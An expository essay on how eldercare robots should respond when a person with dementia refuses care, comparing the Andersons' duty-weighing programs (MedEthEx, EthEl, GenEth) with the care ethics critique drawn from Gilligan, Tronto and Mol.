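# The care ethics critique of eldercare robots that weigh autonomy against harm

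## Eldercare robots and the problem of refusal

Eldercare robots help older people with daily life. Most remind, fetch, monitor or keep company, and a few laboratory models lift. Some researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines can make or follow ethical decisions, want these robots to handle moral conflicts as they arise, especially between respecting a person's wishes and protecting that person from harm. Care ethicists object that good care does not consist in weighing one against the other. The two sides disagree about refusal, which covers any sign, spoken or bodily, that a person does not want an act of care.

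In a hypothetical case, an 84-year-old woman with moderate dementia lives alone. Each morning a mobile robot brings her a tablet and a cup of water, then helps her stand and wash. One morning she pushes the cup away and says no. Her carer comes at noon, and a nurse can join by video within minutes. The case has two variants, which differ only in the tablet. In variant A a missed dose does little harm, while in variant B it does serious harm by evening. Even in variant B, someone can reach her by video or in person before the harm occurs.

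The robot has more open to it than giving in or using force. Its possible responses form a ladder, roughly in order of how hard they press on her:

1. Accept: the robot takes the cup away, and perhaps records the missed dose.
2. Ask again, at once or in twenty minutes.
3. Change the approach: other words, a different drink, the tablet after breakfast instead of before.
4. Warn her of what may happen without the tablet.
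5. Call a person, who may be the carer, the nurse or a relative.
6. Override, which means carrying out the act of care despite the refusal.

The order is only rough. She may find a call to her daughter more intrusive than a third reminder, or she may find it a relief. Crushing a tablet into her yoghurt also overrides her refusal as much as forcing her mouth open would, even though it involves no force.

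### What care robots can do after a refusal

The robot in the example is somewhat more capable than the machines in people's homes. Bringing a drink and prompting someone to take a tablet are feasible, but helping a frail person to stand and wash without a human operator is still at the laboratory stage.

The closest real case appears in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, for which O'Brien (2026) visited Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old with a brain injury and dementia, and his wife Brenda in Durham, New Hampshire. Their wheeled robot, Stretch 4, sells for nearly $30,000 and has a telescoping gripper that can hold out a water bottle for a person to drink from. Several times a day it rolls into the living room, asks him a question, such as whether he wants to exercise now, and tells him to answer yes or no. A care protocol posted on the wall sets out its meal, medicine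 and evening reminders. The robot prompts him about washing only once he has gone into the bathroom, and he washes himself. Brenda can now leave him with the robot while she buys groceries, so he will sometimes refuse when nobody else is in the flat.

That robot comes from a University of New Hampshire project that has put autonomous robots into the homes of people with dementia. Sanborn (2025), in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, described pilots with five families, each lasting about six months. In one household, the robot's tasks included giving an alert when a husband recovering from a hip fracture tried to get out of bed at night. Another participant had asked for a daily reminder to put on the right shoes for his walk, but later found it too intrusive. The research team learned only by talking with him that he objected to the reminder rather than the shoes, because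 he already knew he could manage. UNH (2026) later announced that the robot "ensures that care recipients comply" with its prompts, wording that leaves little room for refusals that should be respected.

Engineers have done most on two responses to refusal: asking again and changing the approach. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot, to guide people with dementia through taking their medicine. It starts with a spoken reminder, adds gestures if that fails, and finally leads the person to the bottle and talks them through each step. When a step times out, the robot repeats or rephrases the instruction, and the researchers wrote prompts for its language model to cover a user who "expresses reluctance". They have tested the system in a laboratory with healthy adults and people who work in dementia care, but not yet with people who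 have dementia. They measured adherence by whether the user completed the task, so a person who understood the request and declined it would count the same as one who got lost halfway. Users spoke to the robot by pressing a record button on its tablet, so it would have little way to recognise a refusal from someone who pushed the cup away without speaking.

It is hard to say how often people refuse such robots. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) gave nine people with dementia a robot to lead them in mental exercises at home for a week. Participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions, a higher rate than carers usually achieve with the same therapy, and relatives often had to help start a session. Participants may have missed the other sessions because they forgot, were tired or did not want to take part.

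In their 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*, computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe a demonstration video in which a reminder robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, has her show it the empty pillbox, and then lectures her on how important the medication is. They thought this was paternalistic if she was a competent adult, and they noted that a relative was watching over the internet with no hint that the woman knew.

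A robot can also call a person. China Daily (2025) reported on a robot, already used in care homes in several Beijing districts, that recognises residents' faces, supervises their medication and alerts the family if someone misses a daily dose. In variant B, such an alert might be all the woman needs. In interviews for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), ten participants wanted the robot to involve a caregiver in some situations, and the dementia care professionals wanted it to recognise when a call was warranted. But seven participants also said that whether a device stays in use at home depends heavily on how much the caregiver will tolerate. If a robot called the carer at every refusal in variant A, the household would probably soon stop using it.

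Nearly all of these robots are unable to override a person's refusal. Most reminder robots have only a voice, a screen and sometimes a light arm, so they cannot force a woman to take a pill she wants to leave on the table. To wash or move her against her will, a robot would have to lift and hold her. In *Into My Arms* (November 2026), Miller, Almheiri and colleagues reported what they believe is the first transfer of a medical mannequin from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid robot without human intervention. The mannequin weighed 15 kg, and the robot's joints limit it to about 35 kg. The robot replayed movements from a simulation, so it was not adjusting to the mannequin in its arms.

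In the simulations, the researchers imitated spasms and tremors by pushing the virtual patient's chest at random moments with forces of 300 to 500 newtons, and the control program learned to hold the body more tightly. That is a sensible response to a spasm. But a person who struggles because she does not want to be lifted also pushes against the robot's arms, and a robot that had learned only to keep its load secure would presumably grip her harder too.

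Few care homes have machines of this kind. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports a national survey by Japan's Care Work Foundation, which found that 66.7% of residential facilities use bed sensors every day and 9.1% use robotic transfer aids, although the state subsidises lifting and bathing robots at up to one million yen each, against 300,000 yen for other devices. Robots that converse with residents are in daily use at 1.0% of services of all types. Demand for machines that touch people does exist, and it comes mainly from those who do the lifting. According to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), 115 South Korean nursing home workers ranked help with moving residents first. Among 104 older people in the same research, 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies and 29.8% worried that fewer people would visit. *Human-Centered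 Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile, who also preferred robots for logistics and heavy work over tasks needing close personal interaction, and wanted humans to keep oversight.

### Ethics for designers and ethics inside the machine

Designers can decide in advance what a robot does after a refusal, or they can build a robot that decides on the spot. Most writing on robots and ethics concerns how people should build, sell and use these machines so that they do little harm. Machine ethics is the smaller branch. Anderson and Anderson define it as developing ethics for machines, "in contrast to developing ethics for human beings who use machines". Its aim is a machine that can resolve an ethical dilemma through its own decision making. Researchers in the field call such a machine an artificial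 moral agent, meaning one that reasons morally about a situation without real-time human input.

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, supplied the vocabulary that both sides use. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he defines ethical impact agents as machines whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety. For example, a cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right sum, and a cockpit alarm sounds when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents adjust or interpret general principles to fit the situation and can work out a reasonable resolution when those principles conflict. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the main example, also have consciousness,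 intentionality and free will. Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents. He considered full agency too ambitious for the time being, and thought that to stop at implicit agents was "to be content with too little".

The woman's tablet illustrates the difference between implicit and explicit agents. Suppose that her nurse marks each medicine in advance as critical or not, and that the robot follows a fixed rule of asking twice, then recording the missed dose, and calling the nurse at once if the medicine is critical. That robot is an implicit agent. It behaves differently in variants A and B, and sensibly in both, but it does no moral reasoning because the nurse and the designers did all of it beforehand. An explicit agent would take in the same facts, compare the rungs of the ladder by some ethical principle and pick one. The two robots might do the same thing on this morning,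 but they would act differently on a morning that the nurse and designers had not foreseen. Machine ethicists see a need for explicit reasoning in such cases because they think designers cannot anticipate every situation an eldercare robot will meet.

Anderson and Anderson mention the view that a neural network that learns to behave ethically falls in a grey area between implicit and explicit ethical agents. The Pepper robot that uses a language model to speak seems to belong there too, because its engineers did not write each reply to a reluctant user and it does not calculate its replies from a stated principle.

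Explicit agents need a principle to follow, and the best-known proposal for eldercare draws on the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties. Each counts in favour of an action, but another duty can outweigh it. Respect for the woman's autonomy counts in favour of taking the cup away. Preventing harm counts in favour of pressing on, weakly in variant A and strongly in variant B. Ross gave no rule for deciding which duty prevails when they conflict. Susan Leigh Anderson proposed that a machine could learn such a rule by generalising from cases in which people agree on the right action, and she and Michael Anderson went on to build eldercare programs along these lines. A program of this type is a duty-weighing reasoner, which scores each possible action on several duties and picks one by a rule for trading them off. Susan Anderson also held that machines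 should not function autonomously in domains where people dispute the correct behaviour. People could dispute whether a refused tablet in moderate dementia falls inside such a domain.

### Where the sides part

Care ethics grew out of the psychologist Carol Gilligan's criticism of moral theories centred on justice. It starts from relationships, dependence and the needs of particular people rather than from general principles that apply to separate individuals. The political theorist Joan Tronto developed it into an account of what good care involves, from noticing a need to paying attention to how the person responds to the help. The philosopher of technology Aimee van Wynsberghe applied it to robots, arguing, as Londoño and colleagues summarise her position, that care is a relational moral practice that nobody should reduce to automating tasks. On this view, the carer's work begins with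 the woman's refusal. She may be frightened of the machine, or sure that she has already taken the tablet, or the water may be too cold. A carer who knows her will try to find out which it is, but weighing a score for autonomy against a score for harm leaves out these reasons.

One of the three questions in dispute is whether robots need to make moral decisions at all. Van Wynsberghe and the philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2018 that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. Their example was Corti, a system that advises a human on the risk that a caller is having a heart attack and leaves the decision to that human. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, the Andersons accepted the distinction but replied that developers are already building autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically,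 so machine ethics will be needed. If the nurse in the eldercare example can always answer within minutes, the robot may never need to do more than contact her.

Another question is whether care can be built into a machine. Adam Poulsen, writing in the same reply, agrees with the critics that carers work out good care within the relationship as they go. He concludes that a care robot should therefore be able to make ethical decisions while it runs, to fit its care to each patient's values. Care ethicists accept the same premise but reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because they doubt that a machine can take part in such a relationship. Moor conceded that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs, and suggested that a database of those needs and the behavioural signs to watch for might partly make up for this.

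The last question is whether the critique, if sound, bars robots from deciding about refusals. A robot's competence would not settle this. Moor observed that a robot might be perfectly able to choose someone's next meal, and she would still be justified in preferring to choose for herself. The question also applies when a robot accepts a refusal. Taking the cup away and telling nobody is a response too, and in variant B it could seriously harm the person who refused. The answer may therefore differ between rungs of the ladder and between variants A and B.

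## The case for robots that weigh duties

A robot that responds well to a refusal in both variants needs some way to get from the facts of the morning to an action. Michael and Susan Anderson want it to use an explicit ethical principle that people can read, question and correct. Engineers have mostly kept machines out of trouble by blocking particular bad behaviours in advance. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), the Andersons argue that such prohibitions fail in situations nobody foresaw and needlessly narrow what the robot can do. Prohibitions also never give a robot a reason to act. If a resident in distress needs somebody to fetch a nurse, a robot that merely avoids forbidden acts could roll past her.

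A principle, as they use the word, ranks every action open to the robot at a given moment, and the robot carries out the highest-ranked one. They expect ethicists to agree on many of the cases from which a machine would learn the principle, because they think people will agree more easily about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. Each part of the principle comes from known cases, so an overseer who asks why the robot rang at ten o'clock can trace the decision to a case and to the people who judged it. An engineer could hardly give that kind of explanation for a robot whose replies come from a language model.

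In Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, researchers who studied robots for people with mild cognitive impairment write that such robots will need ethical guidance functions to help with chores, give medication reminders and carry out safety checks at home.

The Andersons first tried utilitarianism. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an earlier program, Jeremy, that turned Jeremy Bentham's version of the theory into arithmetic. For each person an action would affect, a user rated how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely it was, at 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplied the two numbers, added up the products for each action and returned the action with the highest total. The team gave up on the theory because it can approve of killing one person to save five. Ross's prima facie duties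 avoid that result, but the team thought that without a rule for conflicts between duties, people could justify whatever they already wanted to do. The team set out to keep Ross's duties and add a decision procedure.

### MedEthEx and the patient who says no

MedEthEx, their first program of this kind, advises on one narrow dilemma. When a competent adult rejects a treatment that a health worker has recommended, the worker can accept that decision as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* bear on the choice: nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's quality of life) and respect for autonomy.

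Each action gets a whole number on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. If trying again would probably prevent severe harm, it scores +2 on nonmaleficence and accepting scores −2. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A fully autonomous decision requires the patient to understand enough about the illness and the consequences of refusing, and to be free enough from outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and from inner constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear. No action scores −2 on autonomy, because the dilemma never includes forcing treatment on anyone.

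That leaves 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2), because the harm can be none, some or severe, the benefit can be none, some or large, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. The team gave the learning program four of these cases, with the answers their ethicist thought were right. The scores below are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Patient | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
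|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | (+2, +2, −1) | (−2, −2, +2) | Accept |
| Refuses medicine that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumour | (0, +1, −1) | (0, −1, +1) | Accept |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | (+1, +1, −1) | (−1, −1, +1) | Try again |
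| Refuses safe surgery for a disfiguring facial growth, apparently out of depression | (0, +2, −1) | (0, −2, +1) | Try again |

The program compares two actions by subtracting one set of scores from the other. For the man who refuses the antibiotic, accepting minus trying again gives (−4, −4, 3). Accepting trails by 4 on harm and on benefit, and leads by 3 on autonomy. From the four cases the program learned four clauses, each a set of minimum leads, and one action ranks above another if its leads satisfy any one clause. With informal names added, the clauses are:

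| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | any | any | at least 3 |
| Small stakes | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| Harm | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| Benefit | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept it. The rule also gives the right answers in the other 14 cases, but this test is weaker than it sounds because the project's ethicist supplied those answers too, drawing on a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock.

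Anderson and colleagues rejected fixed weights for each duty as too crude, and the training cases show why. Let n, b and a be the weights for preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3a to be greater than 4(n + b). In the chemotherapy case, trying again leads by 2 on harm and on benefit and trails by 2 on autonomy, so n + b must be greater than a. Together the two cases require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is possible only if a is negative, and then respect for autonomy would count against an action. Scoring a fully autonomous refusal at 6 or more instead of 2 would remove the contradiction, but only by letting autonomy outweigh the other two duties together.

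The learned rule is closer to a veto with exceptions. A fully autonomous refusal always stands, while any other refusal gives way to even the smallest harm that registers on the scale. An objection to weighing has to address this structure as well as the image of scales.

### The refused tablet in numbers

MedEthEx only advises a health worker, who answers its questions about the patient and then decides whether to follow its recommendation. The team began with an adviser partly for that reason. EthEl, their eldercare prototype, acts on the same rule directly. It reminds a person to take medicine and, if the person refuses, decides whether to notify an overseer, who would usually be a doctor. To reuse the rule, the Andersons treated notifying the overseer as the counterpart of trying again.

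The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could come from missing it (none, some or considerable), the hours until that harm is complete, and the same two figures for the medicine's benefit. The scores then change as the hours pass. Anderson and Anderson imagine this in a care home. A resident who is busy talking tells the robot, EthEl, that he will take his medicine later, and it accepts the delay because only a little comfort is at stake. Later, when a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine, EthEl reminds him again. He ignores the reminder, so the robot explains the problem, and when he still does not agree, it tells a nurse.

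The same calculation can apply to the woman's tablet. The numbers are illustrative, since no ethicist has scored her case, and they simplify the choice to two options, accepting the refusal or calling the nurse.

| Variant and assumption | Accept | Call the nurse | Call minus accept | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harm too slight to score | (0, −1, +1) | (0, +1, −1) | (0, 2, −2) | Accept |
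| A, harm scored as "some" | (−1, −1, +1) | (+1, +1, −1) | (2, 2, −2) | Call |
| B, refusal not fully autonomous | (−2, −1, +1) | (+2, +1, −1) | (4, 2, −2) | Call |
| B, refusal fully autonomous | (−2, −1, +2) | (+2, +1, −1) | (4, 2, −3) | Accept |

If the refusal in variant B is less than fully autonomous, calling leads by 4 on harm and trails by 2 on autonomy, which satisfies the harm clause. Accepting the refusal leads by only 2 on autonomy, short of the 3 that the respect clause needs, and satisfies no other clause, so the robot calls. In variant A with no scorable harm, accepting the refusal trails by 2 on benefit and leads by 2 on autonomy. That satisfies the small-stakes clause, so the robot takes the cup away.

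The same sums also determine when the robot acts. If the harm in variant B grows in two equal steps between the eight o'clock morning dose and the eight o'clock evening dose, it reaches 1 at two in the afternoon. The robot would leave her alone until then, and her carer, who comes at noon, might already have persuaded her.

These sensible-looking results depend on hard judgments that somebody has to make before the arithmetic starts. "Little harm" could fairly be a 0 or a 1, and the robot accepts the refusal on one score and calls someone on the other. In variant B, the outcome depends on whether her refusal is fully autonomous. If the robot scored it as fully autonomous, it would take the cup away and tell nobody, because the rule requires this for a competent adult. Yet none of the inputs the Andersons list for EthEl concerns how well the person understands her situation.

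MedEthEx assumes that the patient is competent, and with moderate dementia the woman may not be. A designer might decide that none of her refusals is fully autonomous. The respect clause would then never apply to her, and the robot would call somebody whenever a missed dose would do any harm at all. Many of the people eldercare robots are meant to help would lose the rule's strongest protection for refusals in the same way. The damage is limited because MedEthEx recommends nothing stronger than persuasion, and EthEl does nothing stronger than message the overseer. Neither system can override a refusal, so neither supports the case for a robot that would.

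### How GenEth learns a principle

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, turned the method into a general program that helps ethicists build a principle for any field. It starts with no list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and gives each one an integer for how far it is present or absent in each action. The ethicist also enters which action is right, and the program infers from this a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. It represents an action as a list of integers, one for each duty, and a case as the differences between two such lists, written Δd. Subtracting the worse action's list from the better one's gives a positive case, and the reverse gives a negative one.

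A principle p is a test on a pair of actions:

p(a1, a2) is true if (Δd1 ≥ v1,1 and … and Δdn ≥ vn,1) or … or (Δd1 ≥ v1,m and … and Δdn ≥ vn,m)

Each v is a lower bound, and each bracket is one clause. The MedEthEx table is a principle of this kind, with three duties and four clauses. GenEth finds the bounds by inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from examples marked true or false. The Andersons' own example is a car that can take control from its driver. It starts with three duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy.

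1. Every bound begins at its lowest possible value, here −2. The principle is therefore true of any pair of actions and covers positive and negative cases alike.
2. The ethicist enters a driver who changes lane to avoid an object. The car should leave the driver alone, so the positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). Raising the autonomy bound to −1 excludes the negative case, and the program stops there.
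3. The ethicist enters a driver who drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The car should take over, so the positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The program raises the lane bound to −1 to exclude the new negative case.
4. The first clause now fails to cover the drifting driver, because its autonomy bound is too high. The program adds another clause and raises its bounds until it covers that case and no negative one. The principle becomes (−2, −1, −1) or (−2, 1, −2).

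The process ends when the principle covers every positive case and no negative case. Techniques that need many examples would suit this work badly because ethicists agree on few cases. The Andersons also chose this technique because people can read the principle it produces.

Sometimes no bounds can fit all the verdicts. Suppose that an ethicist scores harm only from −1 to 1 and judges that the robot should accept in variant A but call in variant B. Calling minus accepting comes to 2 on harm and −2 on autonomy both times, so the same pair of numbers would have to be a negative case in A and a positive case in B. The Andersons hold that two cases with identical features cannot have opposite right answers. If the ethicist stands by both verdicts, the scores must leave out a difference between the variants. If the difference is one of degree, the ethicist widens the harm scale to run from −2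 to 2, and variant B becomes (4, −2). If it is one of kind, the ethicist adds a feature, perhaps whether the woman is frightened.

This gives the Andersons a reply to critics who complain that a few integers leave out what matters. A critic who points to the woman's fear has named a missing feature, which the robot could then score. It could do so without feeling anything itself, since the Andersons do not think a machine needs emotions to take suffering into account. The reply works for features that somebody has already named, but it helps less with a reason that nobody thought of until the situation arose.

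The method has another weakness. The program stops at the most general principle that fits its training cases, so it also gives answers, which the Andersons call provisional, for cases that no one has judged. The MedEthEx rule can fail on such cases. Suppose that the tablet prevents some harm but makes the woman so drowsy that she sleeps through her daughter's visits. Calling is 2 points better on harm, 4 worse on benefit and 2 worse on autonomy, which satisfies the harm clause. Accepting her refusal is 4 points better on benefit, which satisfies the benefit clause, so each action outranks the other. The training didn't rule this out because refusing was no better on harm or benefit in any of the 18 original cases. The remedy is to ask ethicists to judge the new case and raise the bounds to fit their answer. But drowsiness is a common side effect, so a robot in her home might well face the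 case before ethicists had judged it.

### The value-driven robot

In 2010 the Andersons put a learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, and described it as the first robot programmed with an ethical principle (Anderson and Anderson, 2010). Nao could find a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email the overseer when necessary (Moral Machines, *machine ethics in scientific american*, 2010). Anderson, Anderson and Berenz later ran a fuller version both in simulation and on a real robot (*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, 2018).

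Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, lay out what is inside it. The robot works from ten yes-or-no perceptions: low battery, fully charged, time for a medication reminder, reminded, refused medication, no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged, warned, and ignored warning. It has six actions:

- charge its battery;
- remind the person to take a medicine, and bring it;
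- engage a person who has not moved for some time;
- warn the person that it will notify an overseer;
- notify the overseer;
- return to a waiting position and seek a task.

The robot's seven duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. A decision tree, which the project's ethicist trained on examples, converts the robot's perceptions into a score for every action on every duty. The robot then ranks the actions using a principle of ten clauses and carries out the top one. In a sample table from Anderson, Anderson and Berenz's *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, reminding scores +1 on honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, so the robot gives the reminder.

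Liao and colleagues also work through a case in which a robot with a full battery has reminded the patient at the proper time and the patient has refused. The actions appear here in the order the principle ranks them. Non-interaction and immobility are left out because every action scores 0 on both.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
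| Notify | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning the patient and notifying the overseer differ only in their effect on autonomy. Warning does less damage to it, so the robot warns first and notifies the overseer if the patient ignores the warning. Both actions rank above leaving to seek a task, the listed option closest to accepting the patient's refusal, because one clause lets an action that scores 1 better on harm win even if it scores up to 2 worse on good.

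Liao and colleagues concede that the robot could not yet explain such a choice, although explanation was one of the main reasons for giving it a principle. The system contained the scores, the clauses and the cases behind them only implicitly. Liao and colleagues propose treating each eligible action as an argument that other arguments can attack. "Warn" defeats "notify" through the clause that favours it for limiting autonomy less, it defeats "seek task" through the clause on harm, and nothing defeats "warn". An overseer could then learn why the robot warned and why it did not go straight to a call. Where two clauses favour opposite actions, as with the drowsy woman, their method treats neither action as preferable.

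The table differs greatly from the graduated responses open to a good carer. Asking again comes last of the six options, and neither changing the approach nor overriding the patient is listed. The robot warns the patient that it will notify an overseer, whereas a nurse would more likely explain what the missed dose might do to her. Accepting a refusal earns no credit for respecting autonomy, and the refusal counts only as a penalty on warning and notifying.

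The ten perceptions also leave out how dangerous the missed dose is, which the overseer had to enter in the 2010 version. The robot would therefore have the same perceptions and scores in variants A and B, and would warn the woman in both. In variant A, it would tell her it was about to report her over a tablet that hardly matters. A designer could fix this by adding a perception for critical medicines, and the Andersons would presumably welcome the correction, because an explicit table makes such a gap easy to find.

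They do not seem to have taken the eldercare robot further. The latest projects listed on the group's website, Machine Ethics, are one from 2020 on using public opinion in policy decisions and one from 2022 on computational ethics. The case for the approach in eldercare still rests on the systems described here.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson checked GenEth's principles with a version of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. They gave each ethicist and the system the same dilemmas and counted how often the two chose the same action. The 28 multiple-choice questions covered medication reminders, reconsidering a rejected treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% came from the system's training cases, and the rest were new. Five ethicists took the test, including the project's own.

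The five ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. The project's ethicist agreed on all 28 questions. The four from outside the project agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21, a combined rate of 85%. All five agreed with the system on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. The Andersons take this as a sign of consensus.

The Andersons want machines to stay out of questions on which ethicists are genuinely split, and their own counts suggest six such splits. The 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 questions, with no more than two on any one, so six questions must have drawn two dissents each. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on those six.

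The most contested dilemma was whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons remark that a machine is less likely to operate in this area because it is so sensitive, and they count medication reminders among the areas better suited to autonomous systems. But EthEl took its rule for reminders from that same dilemma. Once a patient refuses a dose, a reminder also raises the question of whether to accept the refusal or try again.

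If each question in the test offered two actions, guessing would match the system's answers about half the time. The Andersons expect the ethicists to agree with the system more often if the questions are reworded to bring out the ethical features more clearly. They probably would, but partly because the new wording would steer them towards the features that the system already uses. The test included no older people. It also presented each dilemma in words, so it did not cover the robot's ability to recognise a refusal or to judge how much the person understands.

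Where ethicists do disagree, GenEth can help show whether they differ over which features matter, how far each is present or how much each should count. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, who also works on machine ethics for eldercare, would rather have the robot follow the moral values of the person it looks after than those of ethicists. Keeping machines out of disputed cases is a workable rule in many fields, but it is harder to apply when someone refuses a tablet. Under that rule, if ethicists disagree about variant A, the robot should leave the decision to a person. But it would have to call someone to do so, and whether it should call anyone is the point in dispute.

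## The care ethics case against weighing

Care ethicists treat a carer's effort to find out why the woman pushed the cup away as moral work in itself, whereas a reasoner that weighs duties starts only after someone has scored the situation. Most of them have written about families, hospitals and politics rather than robots, so their case against weighing has to be partly reconstructed from their accounts of good care.

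### From Gilligan to Tronto

Care ethics began with a dispute over moral maturity. According to *Care Ethics and the Future of Work* (Ley, 2023), the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had concluded that girls were immature because they focused on close relationships and other people's feelings when making moral decisions. Carol Gilligan, whom he supervised, answered in 1982 that girls had a "different voice" from the dominant one, which put individualism and autonomy first.

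Two years later the philosopher of education Nel Noddings centred ethics on how one person responds to another. In a passage printed in the textbook chapter *Feminist Ethics*, a parent who hears an infant cry feels that something is wrong, goes to the child and comforts it, and only then works out what the matter is. Virginia Held also gave emotion a central place. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) summarises her view that people have to cultivate sympathy and empathy, and correct these feelings through dialogue with the person they care for.

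Joan Tronto's version of care ethics leaves more room for a machine. In *Defining Care* (2008), an extract from her earlier book, she rejects Noddings's view that care is restricted to a relationship between two people and is "essentially nonrational". She sees care as a practice that directs thought and action toward an end and can involve many people. A follower of Noddings could dismiss the robot without asking how it chooses, but a follower of Tronto has to look at what it does at each stage of care.

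### Tronto's phases and moral elements

Berenice Fisher and Tronto defined care as everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'" so that they can live in it as well as possible. They divided it into four phases, and in *Moral Boundaries* (1993) Tronto derived a moral element from each. The right-hand column applies them to a morning when the woman's throat is sore.

| Phase | Moral element | The refused tablet |
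|---|---|---|
| Caring about: noticing a need | Attentiveness | Someone sees her wince before she pushes the cup away |
| Taking care of: accepting responsibility for it | Responsibility | Someone makes it their business to have her throat examined |
| Care-giving: doing the work | Competence | A nurse examines her throat and finds a syrup that she can take instead |
| Care-receiving: the person's response | Responsiveness | She drinks the syrup or refuses that too, and the nurse takes note |

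For Tronto, attentiveness means suspending one's own goals and concerns, an idea she borrows from the philosopher Simone Weil. She counts a failure to notice others as a moral failing, even when it is unintentional. By contrast, a robot that comes into the room to deliver a tablet starts with a goal, which determines what its designers made it look for.

Tronto prefers responsibility to obligation. People usually trace obligations to promises or formal rules, and each duty on a robot's list resembles an obligation in this sense. Responsibility comes from a culture's less explicit expectations and from a person's own part in a situation. Someone may be responsible for meeting a need simply because it will otherwise go unmet.

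Tronto illustrates competence with a teacher whose school orders him to teach mathematics, which he does not know. He may do his best, but the children still learn no mathematics, while the people who gave him the job can say they have taken care of the problem. She accepts that requiring competence brings her close to consequentialism, the view that results decide whether an act is right.

Responsiveness deals with the unequal power between the person who needs care and the person who gives it. Carers have to stay alert to abuse. They should also consider the other person's position as she expresses it, instead of imagining themselves in her place. Van Wynsberghe often calls this element "reciprocity", although Tronto kept the two ideas apart. For Tronto, care-receiving is the only way to know that care has met a need. In her example, a volunteer brings a hot meal to a woman with limited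 mobility. Feeding her would be quicker, but the woman may prefer to feed herself, and a volunteer who ignores this preference meets one need by undermining another.

Tronto later added a fifth phase, caring with. Pirni and colleagues explain it as care in a democratic society, whose citizens look after one another and can rely on others in turn. Its moral qualities are trust and solidarity. In the woman's case, it would mean she can count on her carer, her nurse and her daughter to keep coming, and they can count on one another.

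Tronto never meant care to replace the rest of morality. *Moral Boundaries* retains precepts such as telling the truth, keeping promises and avoiding harm. But she thinks people distort care when they separate its general principles from particular acts of caring, though other writers have since tried to state care as a principle.

### Tinkering and good care

Annemarie Mol, a Dutch ethnographer and philosopher, studied how people live with diabetes and how clinics treat them. She describes care as tinkering, in which carers and patients try something, see how it works out, and adjust the treatment, equipment or daily routine. They work out even the patient's blood sugar target this way, because a suitable figure depends on what the patient's life turns out to allow. With a robot that weighs duties, by contrast, people decide what counts as harm or benefit before the robot starts working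 with the patient.

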